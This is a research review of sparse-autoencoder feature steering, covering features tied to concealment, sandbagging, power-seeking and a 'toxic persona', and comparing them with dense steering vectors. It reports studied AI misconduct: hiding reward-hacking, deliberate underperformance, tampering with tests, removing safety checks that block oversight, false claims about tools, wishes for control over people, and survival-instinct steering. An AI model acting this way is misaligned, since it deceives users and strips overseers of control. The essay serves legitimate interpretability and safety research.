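Comparing answers that hide something with answers that admit it seems more promising. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* does this with a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it was doing so. The author ran 3,573 pairs of prewritten answers through the model. In each pair, one answer concealed this objective and the other confessed it. After a strict correction for the number of features tested, 43 features were more active on the concealing answers.

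The author describes two of these features, and both seem to track style. One is active on stock phrases in which an AI explains what it is designed to do. The other is active on answers that begin with praise, such as calling the question excellent, and then change the subject. The difference between concealing and confessing answers appeared only when the author analyzed the answers without the rest of the conversation. That isn't very surprising, since including a prompt that both answers share would dilute any difference. But whether an answer conceals anything depends on the question, so a feature that distinguishes the answers when the question is left out is probably responding to their wording. The author did no steering and makes no causal claim. Clamping the second feature might just make the model praise every question while still answering honestly.

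*Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* describes a steering experiment on sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The experimenters prompted Llama 3.3 70B to sandbag, then steered it through Goodfire with 15 features: five related to sandbagging, five related to general expertise, and five unrelated to either, as a control. Steering recovered at most about 25% of the model's true capabilities. The results were mixed, and features for sandbagging, deception and awareness of being tested did only slightly better than the unrelated ones.

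If steering with an unrelated feature can partly undo a concealment, the forgotten-word experiment needs the same control. Templeton and colleagues describe two features that made Sonnet admit the truth. Clamping a few dozen unrelated features at twice their maximum activation would show whether those two are special or whether almost any disturbance would stop Sonnet from claiming to have forgotten the word.

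## Inducing power-seeking and general malice

In Sonnet's largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found four features that seem related to an AI takeover, which they labelled self-improving AI, influence and manipulation, coups and treacherous turns, and biding time while hiding strength. In AI safety, a treacherous turn is when a system that cooperated while it was weak turns on people because it has become strong enough to win.

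Most of the text that activates these features is more ordinary than their labels. The top passages for treacherous turns include one about a company that uses a bait-and-switch to buy another, and one about a prosecutor who breaks a promise once the suspect has confessed. Those for manipulation include tips on staying visible to your boss. Only the self-improvement feature is plainly about AI, with passages on machines that learn to reprogram themselves.

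Templeton and colleagues present the four power-related features together with the secrecy feature and write that such features induce matching behavior in Claude. But the example they give is the secrecy feature, which made Sonnet plan to lie. They describe the power-related features only by the text that activates them, so it's unclear what clamping any of them would do. Clamping the treacherous-turn feature on might make Sonnet betray its user, or it might just make Sonnet warn about dishonest prosecutors.

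A fifth feature, for AI that escapes human control and threatens humanity, is active when a user asks Sonnet how it feels. Templeton and colleagues caution that this doesn't imply malicious goals. Sonnet could be using the feature to explain that its makers trained it to be harmless.

Some clamping experiments have induced malicious output more generally. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum activation, and Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and disgust at itself, saying it should be eliminated from the internet. When they clamped a feature for scam emails at ten times its maximum, Sonnet wrote an urgent request for $1,000,000, although it had refused the same prompt without steering. These are single examples, and the hateful one hardly shows a consistently malicious model. The evidence on rates over many answers comes from studies that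 added feature directions instead of clamping.

### Comparing a model before and after harmful training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. To look for the features behind it, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 bad answers in a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting money.

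The researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o before the model was trained as an assistant. They ran the original model and the misaligned copies on the same 44 prompts and computed how much higher each feature's average activation was in the copies. They averaged this increase over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features with the largest average increases. Each feature's number is its rank in this list.

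They then tested the 1,000 candidates on the original GPT-4o by adding each feature's decoder direction at every token, with a strength of 0.4 times the typical activation length. This is close to the best setting for the Eiffel Tower feature in Llama. For the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. They ended up with ten features.

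Comparing models rather than prompts requires a model that already has the trait. The method also misses any feature that would cause malice if turned on but that the harmful training did not raise.

The 10% cap on incoherence is looser than it sounds because, for steering, Wang and colleagues counted only garbled and off-topic answers toward it, not absurd answers or refusals.

### The toxic persona feature

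Steering with feature 10, the most effective of the ten, made 57% of GPT-4o's answers misaligned, compared with 0% without steering. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on offensive remarks by morally dubious characters, and in chat logs on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

Some jailbreaks tell the model to play a character without rules, while others disguise the request, for instance as historical research. A randomly chosen jailbreak of the first kind activates the feature more strongly than a jailbreak of another kind about 93% of the time, and more strongly than an ordinary prompt about 96% of the time.

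This is the main reason Wang and colleagues call it a persona feature. They think it represents a simulated character with consistent traits rather than a single trait. The steered answers, whose style they describe as comically evil, fit that reading. When a user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, it asked for "unlimited control over the lives of all people". When asked to design a religion, it proposed one built on fear and ritual sacrifice.

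Wang and colleagues also found a reason why narrow training might activate such a broad feature. When they added the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o, the bad answers in the training data became more probable, and nearly all the sets of good answers became less probable. Training that rewards bad medical advice can therefore make progress by strengthening the toxic persona direction, which also produces other behaviors that were not trained. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned copies suppressed their misalignment.

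If that's right, persona features are a good way to induce malice, but it is hard to use them to induce power-seeking alone, because a character who wants to rule the world is also likely to recommend crime and insult people.

### What the graders counted

Wang and colleagues defined misalignment as malicious intent to harm or control people, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. A second copy of GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5 for how evil it was, and scores of 4 and 5 counted as misaligned. The researchers replaced refusals and garbled, off-topic or absurd answers with new samples, so the 57% is a share of the valid answers.

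Under these rules, expressing a wish for power doesn't count by itself if the question invited it, as several of the prompts do, such as the one about what the model would do as ruler of the world. Such an answer may be undesirable in an assistant, but it isn't malicious or illegal, and counting it would partly measure how leading the questions are. The wish counts if the answer describes getting or using the power harmfully, for example by becoming dictator for life. It also counts if the question didn't invite it, as when a question about dinner guests leads to talk of taking over the world.

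The rules let graders set aside an obviously satirical answer as absurd, unless it was harmful or evil. A comic-book villain's speech therefore scores as misaligned, even if the graders thought that the model was joking.

### Different features, different misbehavior

Wang and colleagues also ran a larger set of 179 prompts, grouped by type of misbehavior. The table gives the percentage of bad answers for six of the ten features, the original GPT-4o, and eight copies of it trained on bad advice.

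| Feature added | Misaligned overall | Power-seeking | Illegal advice | Factual errors | Avoiding oversight | Satirical or absurd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 57 | 68 | 54 | 0 | 31 | 1 |
| Sarcastic advice | 43 | 63 | 76 | 0 | 26 | 18 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 38 | 78 | 43 | 22 | 40 | 39 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 23 | 70 | 78 | 18 | 65 | 59 |
| "What not to do" | 15 | 61 | 30 | 10 | 24 | 10 |
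| First-person narrative | 6 | 6 | 18 | 5 | 35 | 2 |
| None (original GPT-4o) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| None (trained on bad advice) | 56–71 | 59–79 | 83–96 | 61–92 | 6–60 | 0–14 |

The first column uses the main 44 prompts and the grading rules above. The other columns have their own prompts and graders, so a power-seeking rate of 68% is not part of the 57%.

Five features raised the power-seeking rate above 60%, and four of them, which are related but not identical, respond mainly to sarcasm. The fifth feature in the table, which activates on sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense, produced 61% on power-seeking but only 15% on overall misalignment. One explanation for the gap is that the power-seeking graders count wishes that the main grader would not count as misaligned. Another is that the questions themselves elicit most of the power-seeking answers. If a model is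 asked what it would do as ruler of the world and gives the opposite of a sensible answer, it will describe a tyranny, even if its answers to other questions show no power-seeking.

None of the ten features isolates power-seeking, but their side effects differ, which suggests that they aren't all merely weakening GPT-4o's safety training. The toxic persona feature caused illegal advice but no factual errors, while the sarcasm and satire feature caused both. A feature for scathing reviews, which isn't in the table, made GPT-4o pick the worse of two job candidates 77% of the time, yet only 6% of its answers were misaligned overall.

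Researchers who want to study a model fine-tuned on bad advice also can't recreate it by steering with one of these features. The fine-tuned models got facts wrong at least 61% of the time, and no single feature came close to matching that. The gap isn't surprising, since those models were trained on wrong answers.

### Four open models

Vetter and colleagues repeated the work on four models whose weights are public. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, made one change to the comparison. Instead of comparing a model before and after harmful training, they trained one copy on harmful answers and another on good answers in the same subject. For each feature $i$, they computed the activation shift

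$$\Delta_i = Z_i^{\text{mis}} - Z_i^{\text{align}}$$

where $Z_i$ is the feature's average value over all tokens of the 44 prompts. A feature that rises merely because both copies have read a lot of medical text then cancels out.

They took the 200 features with the largest positive shift in each of three subjects, read the labels, and picked about 30 candidates per model by hand, favoring those for jailbreaks, manipulation, toxic content and sarcasm. They then added each candidate's direction at every token in a model without harmful training. Like the OpenAI researchers, they reported the best result among those with at most 10% incoherent answers.

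| Model | Candidates that worked | Best feature | Misalignment rate with that feature | Rate after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 25–35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | Megalomaniacal declarations | About 35% | 17–28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 23–27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 21–27% |

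Of the 126 candidates, 25 (20%) worked. The standard for "worked" was low, since the weakest produced a misalignment rate of only about 4%.

The 62% for Gemma 3 is an outlier even within that model, where the second-best feature reached 12.5%. The best feature resembles the toxic persona in GPT-4o and is active on prompts that try to put an assistant into an "evil" mode. When its direction was added, Gemma called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans. It sometimes added that its suggestions were hypothetical, which suggests that some of the original assistant's behavior remained.

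Gemma 2 had three features with rates above 30%, and each produced a different kind of malice in response to the same prompt. The first produced declarations like "One world, one people, all worshipping me", the second produced moralizing about the proper roles of men and women, and the third produced calls for people to mobilize. Vetter and colleagues say that most of the successful features involve the pursuit of power and control, with ethics treated as an obstacle.

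Llama's best feature activates on over-the-top propaganda and grandiose titles, much like the praise features in Sonnet and Llama. Surprisingly, given the work on flattery, a judge rated a quarter of the steered answers misaligned. This is probably because a model can apply such language to itself as well as to the user, and a model that gives itself grand titles sounds like a tyrant. A researcher who chose this feature by its label to induce flattery could get misaligned answers instead.

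These rates aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. Vetter and colleagues asked only eight questions and sampled 30 answers to each. GPT-4o mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Its instructions contain no exception for harmless wishes for power and give top priority to not missing a harmful answer. The researchers acknowledge that critics have called this test unrealistic and sensitive to its thresholds.

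To check whether any feature would have worked as well, they steered Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen with 50 features drawn at random from those with the largest shifts. The best coherent misalignment rate averaged 0.06% to 0.20% for the random features and 2.2% to 4.6% for the hand-picked ones. This is good evidence that the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model, though the reported comparison leaves out Gemma 3, which had the most striking result. The averages also show that a typical hand-picked feature had little effect.

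Labels do seem useful for narrowing down a list of features. In the same comparison, the random features did almost nothing, even though they had also risen after harmful training. Choosing features by their labels raised the success rate to one in five.

Arditi and Chen had already reported misaligned persona features in Llama and Qwen in 2025. Those features include three of Vetter and colleagues' four successful features for Llama and one of their five for Qwen. The overlap is encouraging because the two teams selected features differently. But both used the SAEs that Arditi and Chen had trained, so the overlap doesn't show that a newly trained SAE would contain the same features.

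### Why the largest change is a poor guide

Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature had risen and how well it induced misalignment. In Gemma 2, for instance, a feature for sarcastic praise ranked fourth or fifth in all three subjects and reached a misalignment rate of 10%. The feature for gender roles ranked between 32nd and 166th and reached 35%.

Harmful training changes many things at once, and some of the features that rise are presumably by-products. Attribution can help to separate the causes from the by-products, but the version described earlier needs a single telltale word. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used whole answers instead. For a prompt and an answer that a misaligned model gave to it, they computed

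$$\delta_i = -\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} J\cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big)\,\big((\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

at each token of the prompt and took the average. Here $J$ is the model's loss on the answer, which is high when the model finds the answer improbable, and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation over many prompts. The first factor, with the minus sign, estimates how much a push along the feature's direction would raise the answer's probability. The second measures how far the activation already extends in that direction compared with the average. They then subtracted the result for an acceptable answer to the same prompt, so that whatever the two answers share mostly cancels.

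This method used only 35 pairs of answers and doesn't need a second model for comparison. Among the 100 features with the highest scores, more could steer a well-behaved model toward misalignment than among the 100 that had risen most.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing repeated the search on a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't, and the same feature, which they call "provocative", ranked first. It activates on heated political arguments, and steering with it produces aggressive, incendiary answers. Adding its direction to a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature they tested in either case.

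This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one feature controls one trait. Flattery and malice look like opposites, and anyone who tested this feature only for undesirable validation would have taken it for a sycophancy feature. Perhaps both behaviors reflect a tendency to respond too intensely, so that the model agrees emphatically with a user who has a strong opinion and rants at one who doesn't. Dupre la Tour and Mossing say only that the overlap is surprising and deserves more study.

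Harmful training also makes some features less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most in GPT-4o. Many of the features that best repaired the misaligned models relate to giving advice and answering questions. The feature whose activation fell most is strongly active where an assistant's reply begins. Adding its direction back to the misaligned models reduced their misalignment to below 1%, with less than 1% of answers incoherent.

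Many of the features that were best at repair had only a limited effect in making the original GPT-4o malicious when subtracted from it. Suppressing a model's helpful-assistant features doesn't necessarily make it malicious. Templeton and colleagues saw something similar when they clamped Sonnet's assistant feature to −2 times its maximum. When asked who it was, Sonnet replied that it was a person who was there to help.

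### Whether villainous talk is power-seeking

These results arguably do not show power-seeking. A system that seeks power tries to gain or keep control, whether or not it says so, and one that was good at it would have good reason to keep quiet. The steered models instead announce a wish to be worshipped when asked a hypothetical question, and they gain nothing by it. The tests give high scores for such announcements, so a model that clamping made patient and discreet in seeking power would score close to zero.

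The text that activates these features also suggests that a model with one of them turned up may be imitating a villain. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for the text that most activates 23 of their successful features. They found many villains from fiction and role-play, accounts of domination and abuse, and writing that was merely sarcastic or cynical.

Two results from Gemma 3 make it hard to choose features by their apparent connection with AI and power. A feature for AI, space colonization and dystopian futures, which promotes words such as "totalitarian" and "genocide", produced a misalignment rate of about 4%, the lowest of the nine features that worked. But subtracting it from the copy trained on bad medical advice cut that copy's misalignment rate from 35% to 4%. The feature seems to contribute to existing malice but not to be enough to cause it. The same could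 easily be true of the Sonnet feature for self-improving AI.

On the other hand, a model playing a malicious character might also act maliciously if it had the chance. Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this. They trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests that checked its code. The resulting model scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, but it was more likely than a comparison model to remove safety checks in scenarios where they interfered with its objective, such as making its own software run more efficiently. It was also more likely to confidently answer questions that required tools it didn't have.

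They then looked for features that had become more active in the cheating model and added them to the original GPT-4o. A feature for descriptions of crimes increased sabotage of the safety checks the most. A feature for characters who lie to one another was the second most effective at producing the false claims about tools, so at least one feature with a deception label does make a model mislead people. Both features raised the scores on both tests. The toxic persona feature also increased the sabotage, but not the false claims.

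A feature that makes GPT-4o talk like a villain can also make it more willing to remove oversight, which is more concerning than anything it says about ruling the world. The cheating model sabotaged oversight without talking like a villain, so selecting features by their effect on villainous answers may miss some that matter more. Even in the larger set of prompts, the feature for first-person narrative hardly affected power-seeking, but it raised the rate of avoiding oversight to 35%, slightly more than the toxic persona feature did.

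The sabotage scenarios don't establish the model's motive. They give the model a goal that conflicts with the safety checks, so it might remove them to be more efficient rather than to free itself from control. The motive is also unclear in the one clamping result that comes close to an action. Templeton and colleagues clamped a Sonnet feature for backdoors, and the model wrote code that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it. The code would do harm if someone ran it, but Sonnet included helpful comments and variable names such as `socket_backdoor`, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide the backdoor.

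To separate power-seeking from zeal for the assigned task, a researcher could clamp a feature while the model works as an agent on a dull task, such as sorting files, and leave an administrator password where the model will find it. In one version the password would speed up the work, and in another it would make no difference. If the model took the password only in the first version, that would suggest zeal. If it took the password in both versions and left this out of its report, that would be much stronger evidence that the feature represents power-seeking than if clamping it made the model ask to be worshipped.

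## Clamped features against dense steering vectors

The features that made GPT-4o malicious also changed its accuracy, tone and legal advice. That counts against features only if another method would have changed the model's other behavior less. The natural comparison is with a dense steering vector, which is the difference between average activations and needs no dictionary.

People who call features cleaner than steering vectors may mean that a feature produces more of the trait before the text becomes incoherent. They may also mean that a feature disturbs other behavior less when both methods produce the same amount of the trait, which matters most for studying one trait in isolation. Or they may just mean that a feature takes less labelled data. A method could easily do better on one of these measures and worse on another. A vector built from a thousand well-matched examples might produce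 more fluent flattery than any single feature, but someone would have to write those examples.

### Why the strengths have to match

Comparing the side effects of a clamped feature and a dense vector can mislead when the two induce different amounts of the target behavior. Suppose a flattery feature makes 60% of answers flattering and lowers accuracy on factual questions by ten points, while a dense vector makes 30% flattering and lowers accuracy by three points. If the researcher turned the feature down until it also reached 30%, its accuracy loss might fall to two points, which is less than the vector's. These figures are invented, but the problem is real because the two methods use different units of strength. A feature's strength is often a multiple of its maximum activation, while a dense vector's strength is a multiple of whatever length the subtraction gave.

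Scaling the clamped feature and the steering vector so that both change the activations by the same length makes the comparison only a little fairer. Later layers may respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another, so two changes of equal length can have very different effects on the output.

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, match the change in the output instead. For method $m$ at strength $\alpha$, they compute

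$$D_m(\alpha) = \Big\langle\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{m,0}(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_{m,\alpha}(\cdot \mid c)\big) \Big\rangle_c$$

Here $c$ is a passage from a fixed set, and $p_{m,0}$ and $p_{m,\alpha}$ are the probabilities of every possible next token at strengths zero and $\alpha$. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. The researchers ran each method at many strengths, found the strength at which the shift reached 0.05 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information), and compared the methods at those strengths. A change from even odds between two tokens to about 65 to 35 is a shift of roughly that size.

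The paper's own method trains the features at one layer to predict those at the next. At this common shift, it moved the sentiment of Gemma 2 2B's text about a third further than an ordinary SAE did, and its gain in truthfulness was about two thirds larger. The methods ranked in the same order at shifts of 0.01 and 0.10. So shifts of the same size can differ quite a lot in how much of the intended change they produce.

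Kaneko and colleagues compared only methods that use sparse features, and they added combinations of many features at every layer. Comparing clamped features with dense steering vectors would require running the same test with one clamped feature and one dense vector, which nobody seems to have done.

Such a test would have to measure the shift on the model's own answers too, because clamping and adding differ only where the feature is already on, which may be rare in fixed text. It would also need a shift larger than 0.05 nats, which is mild. A model that calls its user an unmatched genius has probably shifted much further. Kaneko and colleagues caution that equal output shifts don't guarantee equal specificity.

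For a trait, it may be simpler to tune each method until a judge finds the trait in the same share of answers, and then compare the methods' other effects. This takes more computing because the model has to write full answers at every strength. Most published comparisons instead use the strength that works best for each method and compare the scores, which tests how much of the concept a method can produce while the text stays coherent.

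### Vectors from a few examples

In an early comparison, Templeton and colleagues found that steering vectors built from a few examples mostly failed where features had worked.

A rough calculation shows why so few examples might not be enough. Suppose the difference between each pair of examples consists of the true direction, with length 1, plus unrelated noise of length $r$ at right angles to it. If the noise varies independently from pair to pair, averaging over $N$ pairs shrinks it to about $r/\sqrt{N}$. The cosine similarity between the resulting vector and the true direction is then

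$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2/N}}$$

If the noise in each pair is ten times as long as the signal, the cosine similarity between the averaged vector and the true direction is about 0.22 for 5 pairs, 0.58 for 50 and 0.95 for 1,000. A vector from five pairs would point mostly in irrelevant directions, even if the method is sound. More pairs wouldn't remove traits that every positive example shares, such as length or warmth, because averaging only cancels what varies from pair to pair.

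The Sonnet result is therefore good evidence that features need fewer examples once a dictionary exists, but much weaker evidence about how a feature compares with a carefully built vector. The comparison also started from cases where features worked. A fairer comparison would choose the traits beforehand and count the failures for both methods.

### AxBench

AxBench, the benchmark whose scoring the Eiffel Tower experimenters borrowed, gave the dense vectors more data and got the opposite result. It takes its concepts from the published labels of GemmaScope features. A language model writes text with and without each concept, and the dense methods learn a direction from that text. The SAE method instead uses the feature that the label came from. Each method then steers Gemma 2 while the model follows ordinary instructions, and a judge model rates each answer on how well it expresses the concept,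 how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is.

The scores for Gemma 2 9B, out of 2, were:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Dense vector (difference of averages) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.191 | 0.140 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses relatively little compute because it trains only a small set of extra weights. The prompting score doesn't depend on a layer the way the others do, and the two columns are nearly the same.

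Neither method steered well by these scores, and both were far behind prompting. The dense vector clearly beat the feature at layer 20 but only barely at layer 31. An answer with no zero rating on any of the three counts scores at least 1, so at most about a third of the dense vector's answers and a fifth of the feature's can have been acceptable on all three.

AxBench's SAE scores come from adding the decoder direction. AxBench also tested clamping, which did worse than adding, although clamping did better in the Eiffel Tower experiment. The low scores therefore can't be explained by a failure to try clamping.

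The more serious complaint is that a feature's published label can be wrong. The SAE method then steers with a feature for something else and scores zero on the concept. The dense vector doesn't have this problem because it learns from text written to match the label, even if the label misdescribes the feature. AxBench therefore tests the dictionary and its automatic labels together. That is fair to someone who plans to pick features by searching the labels, but it underrates how well the best feature in the dictionary can steer. When Arad and colleagues chose features by their output scores, the SAE scores rose above those of the dense vector in the table.

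### New labels for the same kind of dictionary

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied to AxBench in May 2026 by relabelling the features. Instead of asking a language model what a feature means, they used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, whose users had tagged them with topics such as "baseball". They treated each feature as a detector, which predicts a tag when the feature is active on more than a certain fraction of a post's tokens. They then scored how well each feature detects each tag:

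$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$ is the number of posts where the feature correctly predicts the tag, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and the researchers set the constant $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss. This favors features that are rarely active outside the topic.

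They dropped tags with too few posts and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. They also changed the steering method, clamping each feature and keeping the error term, as Templeton and colleagues had done. They tried 20 strengths from 100 to 575 and chose the best one for each feature, whereas AxBench, by their account, had used a single strength for all features. They chose the strengths on some answers and scored the features on others, so that a strength that did well by chance would not inflate the score.

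On several forums, the clamped features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline but worse than prompting. Going by the published LoRA figures, their score was near 0.6, three to four times what AxBench had reported for SAEs. This ratio is approximate because the layers differ slightly.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the choice of features and their labels. When Jørgensen and Hansen picked 100 features at random and kept the old labels, the scores were about as low as AxBench's. The features their method chose steered better than random ones even with the old labels. Filtering by output score helped only modestly, and a sparser dictionary made little difference.

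The sample answers show what a decent score means. With a feature for alcohol clamped, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. That answer scored 1.5. With a feature for China clamped, the model answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which scored zero because it ignored the question. Some of the zeros look harsh. With a feature for Spain clamped, the model wrote a comment in Spanish in a piece of code, and the judge gave it zero for the concept.

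The reply shows that a dictionary contains some features that steer well, and that the old labels made them hard to find. It's less clear that these features steer better than dense vectors, because Jørgensen and Hansen compared them with AxBench's published scores for dense vectors, which were measured on other concepts. They did rerun prompting on the new topics, and its score rose too, possibly because a one-word tag is easier to work into an answer than a long automatic label. The scores for dense vectors might also have risen on the new topics for the same reason.

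The two tests also choose concepts differently. AxBench fixes the concept first and measures how well each method can produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen test only concepts that some feature in the dictionary detects well. Someone who wants a model that conceals its goals also starts with a fixed concept, and can't replace it with one that the dictionary has a better feature for.

Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their method on one layer and seven of the forums, and it also worked on a layer and forums they had held back, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation for the result in Gemma. But they couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same approach. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than in products.

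This dispute is almost entirely about steering models toward topics, and the alcohol feature shows why the results may not apply to traits. A model that urges moderation in drinking counts as a success on AxBench, so a deception feature that made the model warn users about liars would also count as one.

### Whether sparsity itself helps

If features steer well, sparsity might not be the reason. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) tested this in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* by training pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the penalty on feature values. One used L1, the sum of the values' sizes, which pushes small values to zero. The other used L2, the sum of their squares, which shrinks large values but tends to leave many small ones above zero.

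The researchers had the model find a path through a small maze made of text, and steered it toward a short path, a safe path that avoided walls, or a long path. For each kind, they computed a prototype, the average feature values over example answers, and then used gradients to move the current values toward the target prototype. They measured non-target drift, which is how much the distance to the other two prototypes changed along the way. Steering toward "short", for example, should change the distance to "safe" as little as possible.

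Both versions got about equally close to their targets, but the L2 version drifted more across all three models and all three targets, by a factor of up to 4.9 with the stronger penalty. This is probably the most direct evidence that sparsity reduces side effects. However, drift is a distance inside each autoencoder, so the result shows fewer side effects on the features but doesn't show whether the model's behavior also had fewer.

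The same researchers also compared behavior when they applied the same gradient method to SAE features and directly to the model's dense activations. The two versions succeeded about equally often, with the SAE ahead by at most 1.5 percentage points. In all nine combinations of model and target, the SAE version produced fewer invalid paths, such as ones that run through a wall, by 0.5 to 6.6 points. Invalid paths are a side effect, so this is close to a comparison of side effects at equal success rates, which is the evidence one would want. The SAE's benefit looks real but small.

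The advantage may not carry over to clamping. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas edited attention queries, which determine what earlier text an attention head attends to, rather than the residual stream. They also adjusted many features together, differently for each answer. When they used a fixed direction instead, the advantage nearly vanished. In one task, feedback on students' code had to fit one of six levels of thinking, from remembering to creating. According to GPT-4o, the feedback fit the intended level 17.1% of the time with a fixed direction in SAE features and 16.5% with a fixed dense direction in the same queries. A dense vector in the residual stream reached 22.2%.

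A third test suggests that how a researcher applies a direction can matter more than whether it is sparse. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas used no SAE. On TruthfulQA, they compared a standard dense vector, added to Qwen's residual stream, with gradient steering of dense queries. Gradient steering scored slightly higher on truthful and informative answers (0.74 against 0.69) while changing the model's next-token probabilities about 45 times less on average. A researcher who compared a carefully optimized feature with a crudely added dense vector could easily misattribute such a difference to sparsity.

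### Repairing a dense vector with features

A researcher doesn't have to choose between the two methods. Wang and colleagues, whose refined vector induced more sycophancy in Llama 3 8B Instruct than the original dense vector did, combine them as

$$\mathbf{v}' = \alpha_1 \mathbf{v} - \alpha_2 \mathbf{v}_{\text{noise}} + \alpha_3 \mathbf{v}_{\text{useful}}$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the dense vector, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{noise}}$ comes from its irrelevant features and $\mathbf{v}_{\text{useful}}$ from relevant features that the examples missed. To find the missing features, they compare labels. A candidate scores highly if its label resembles those of the relevant features more than those of the irrelevant ones.

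They ran the same test on four other behaviors, again with 50 training pairs and 50 test questions for each. The percentages below are the share of answers that showed the behavior.

| Behavior | Unsteered | Selected features only | Dense vector | Refined vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival instinct | 72 | 74 | 78 | 88 |
| Accepting correction | 88 | 86 | 86 | 98 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 24 | 26 | 34 | 44 |
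| Hallucination | 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 |

These are mostly traits rather than topics, so the table is more relevant here than AxBench. Survival instinct is the closest to power-seeking. The dense vector beat the selected features on three of these behaviors, tied on the fourth, and also won on sycophancy. All the methods added directions, so none of these results test clamping. With 50 questions, a four-point gap is only two answers, but the results fairly consistently favor the dense vector.

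The refined vector did best every time, although tuning probably explains part of its lead. For accepting correction, Wang and colleagues report results from 86% to 98% across 25 combinations of $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$. The median, 90%, is only slightly better than no steering.

The feature counts support the common complaint that subtraction also picks up irrelevant features. Of the features that were more active on the positive examples, an average of 104 per behavior seemed irrelevant and fewer than 8 relevant. A language model classified the features from their labels, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the imbalance is large.

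Across the five behaviors, the dense vector averaged 45.6%. Removing its irrelevant features raised this to 49.2%, while adding the missing features raised it to 52.8%. So at least for inducing a trait, the missing features seem to have mattered more than the irrelevant ones. The irrelevant features may still have had side effects, such as making the model more apologetic. Wang and colleagues wouldn't have detected these, because they measured only the trait and how repetitive the text was.

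The clearest gain was a reduction in the training data needed. On sycophancy, a refined vector from 10 training examples did as well as an ordinary dense vector from 1,000. This fits the Sonnet result and suggests that a dictionary is a useful source of concepts even for someone who steers with a dense vector.

The researchers also varied the number of features for survival instinct. Using five or fewer had little effect, but the method outperformed the dense vector at 13 features and worked best with about 15 to 20. These results suggest that clamping one feature is unlikely to induce such a trait, though they may partly reflect which features the researchers chose.

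### The best case for each on traits

A dense vector built from carefully chosen examples can be quite specific. Vennemeyer and colleagues' vector for false agreement, for example, hardly affected praise or true agreement in Qwen. No published test of a clamped trait feature shows similar specificity. For flattery, the closest direct comparison between clamped features and persona vectors was too small, and its results too dependent on the choice of variant, to settle much.

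Clamped features may have an advantage over dense steering vectors, at least for deception. Building a dense vector requires examples of the trait, and convincing examples of a model deceiving its user are hard to get. If a researcher writes them or tells the model to pretend, the vector may capture the pretending instead of deception. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from ordinary text, so a researcher may find a deception feature without such examples.

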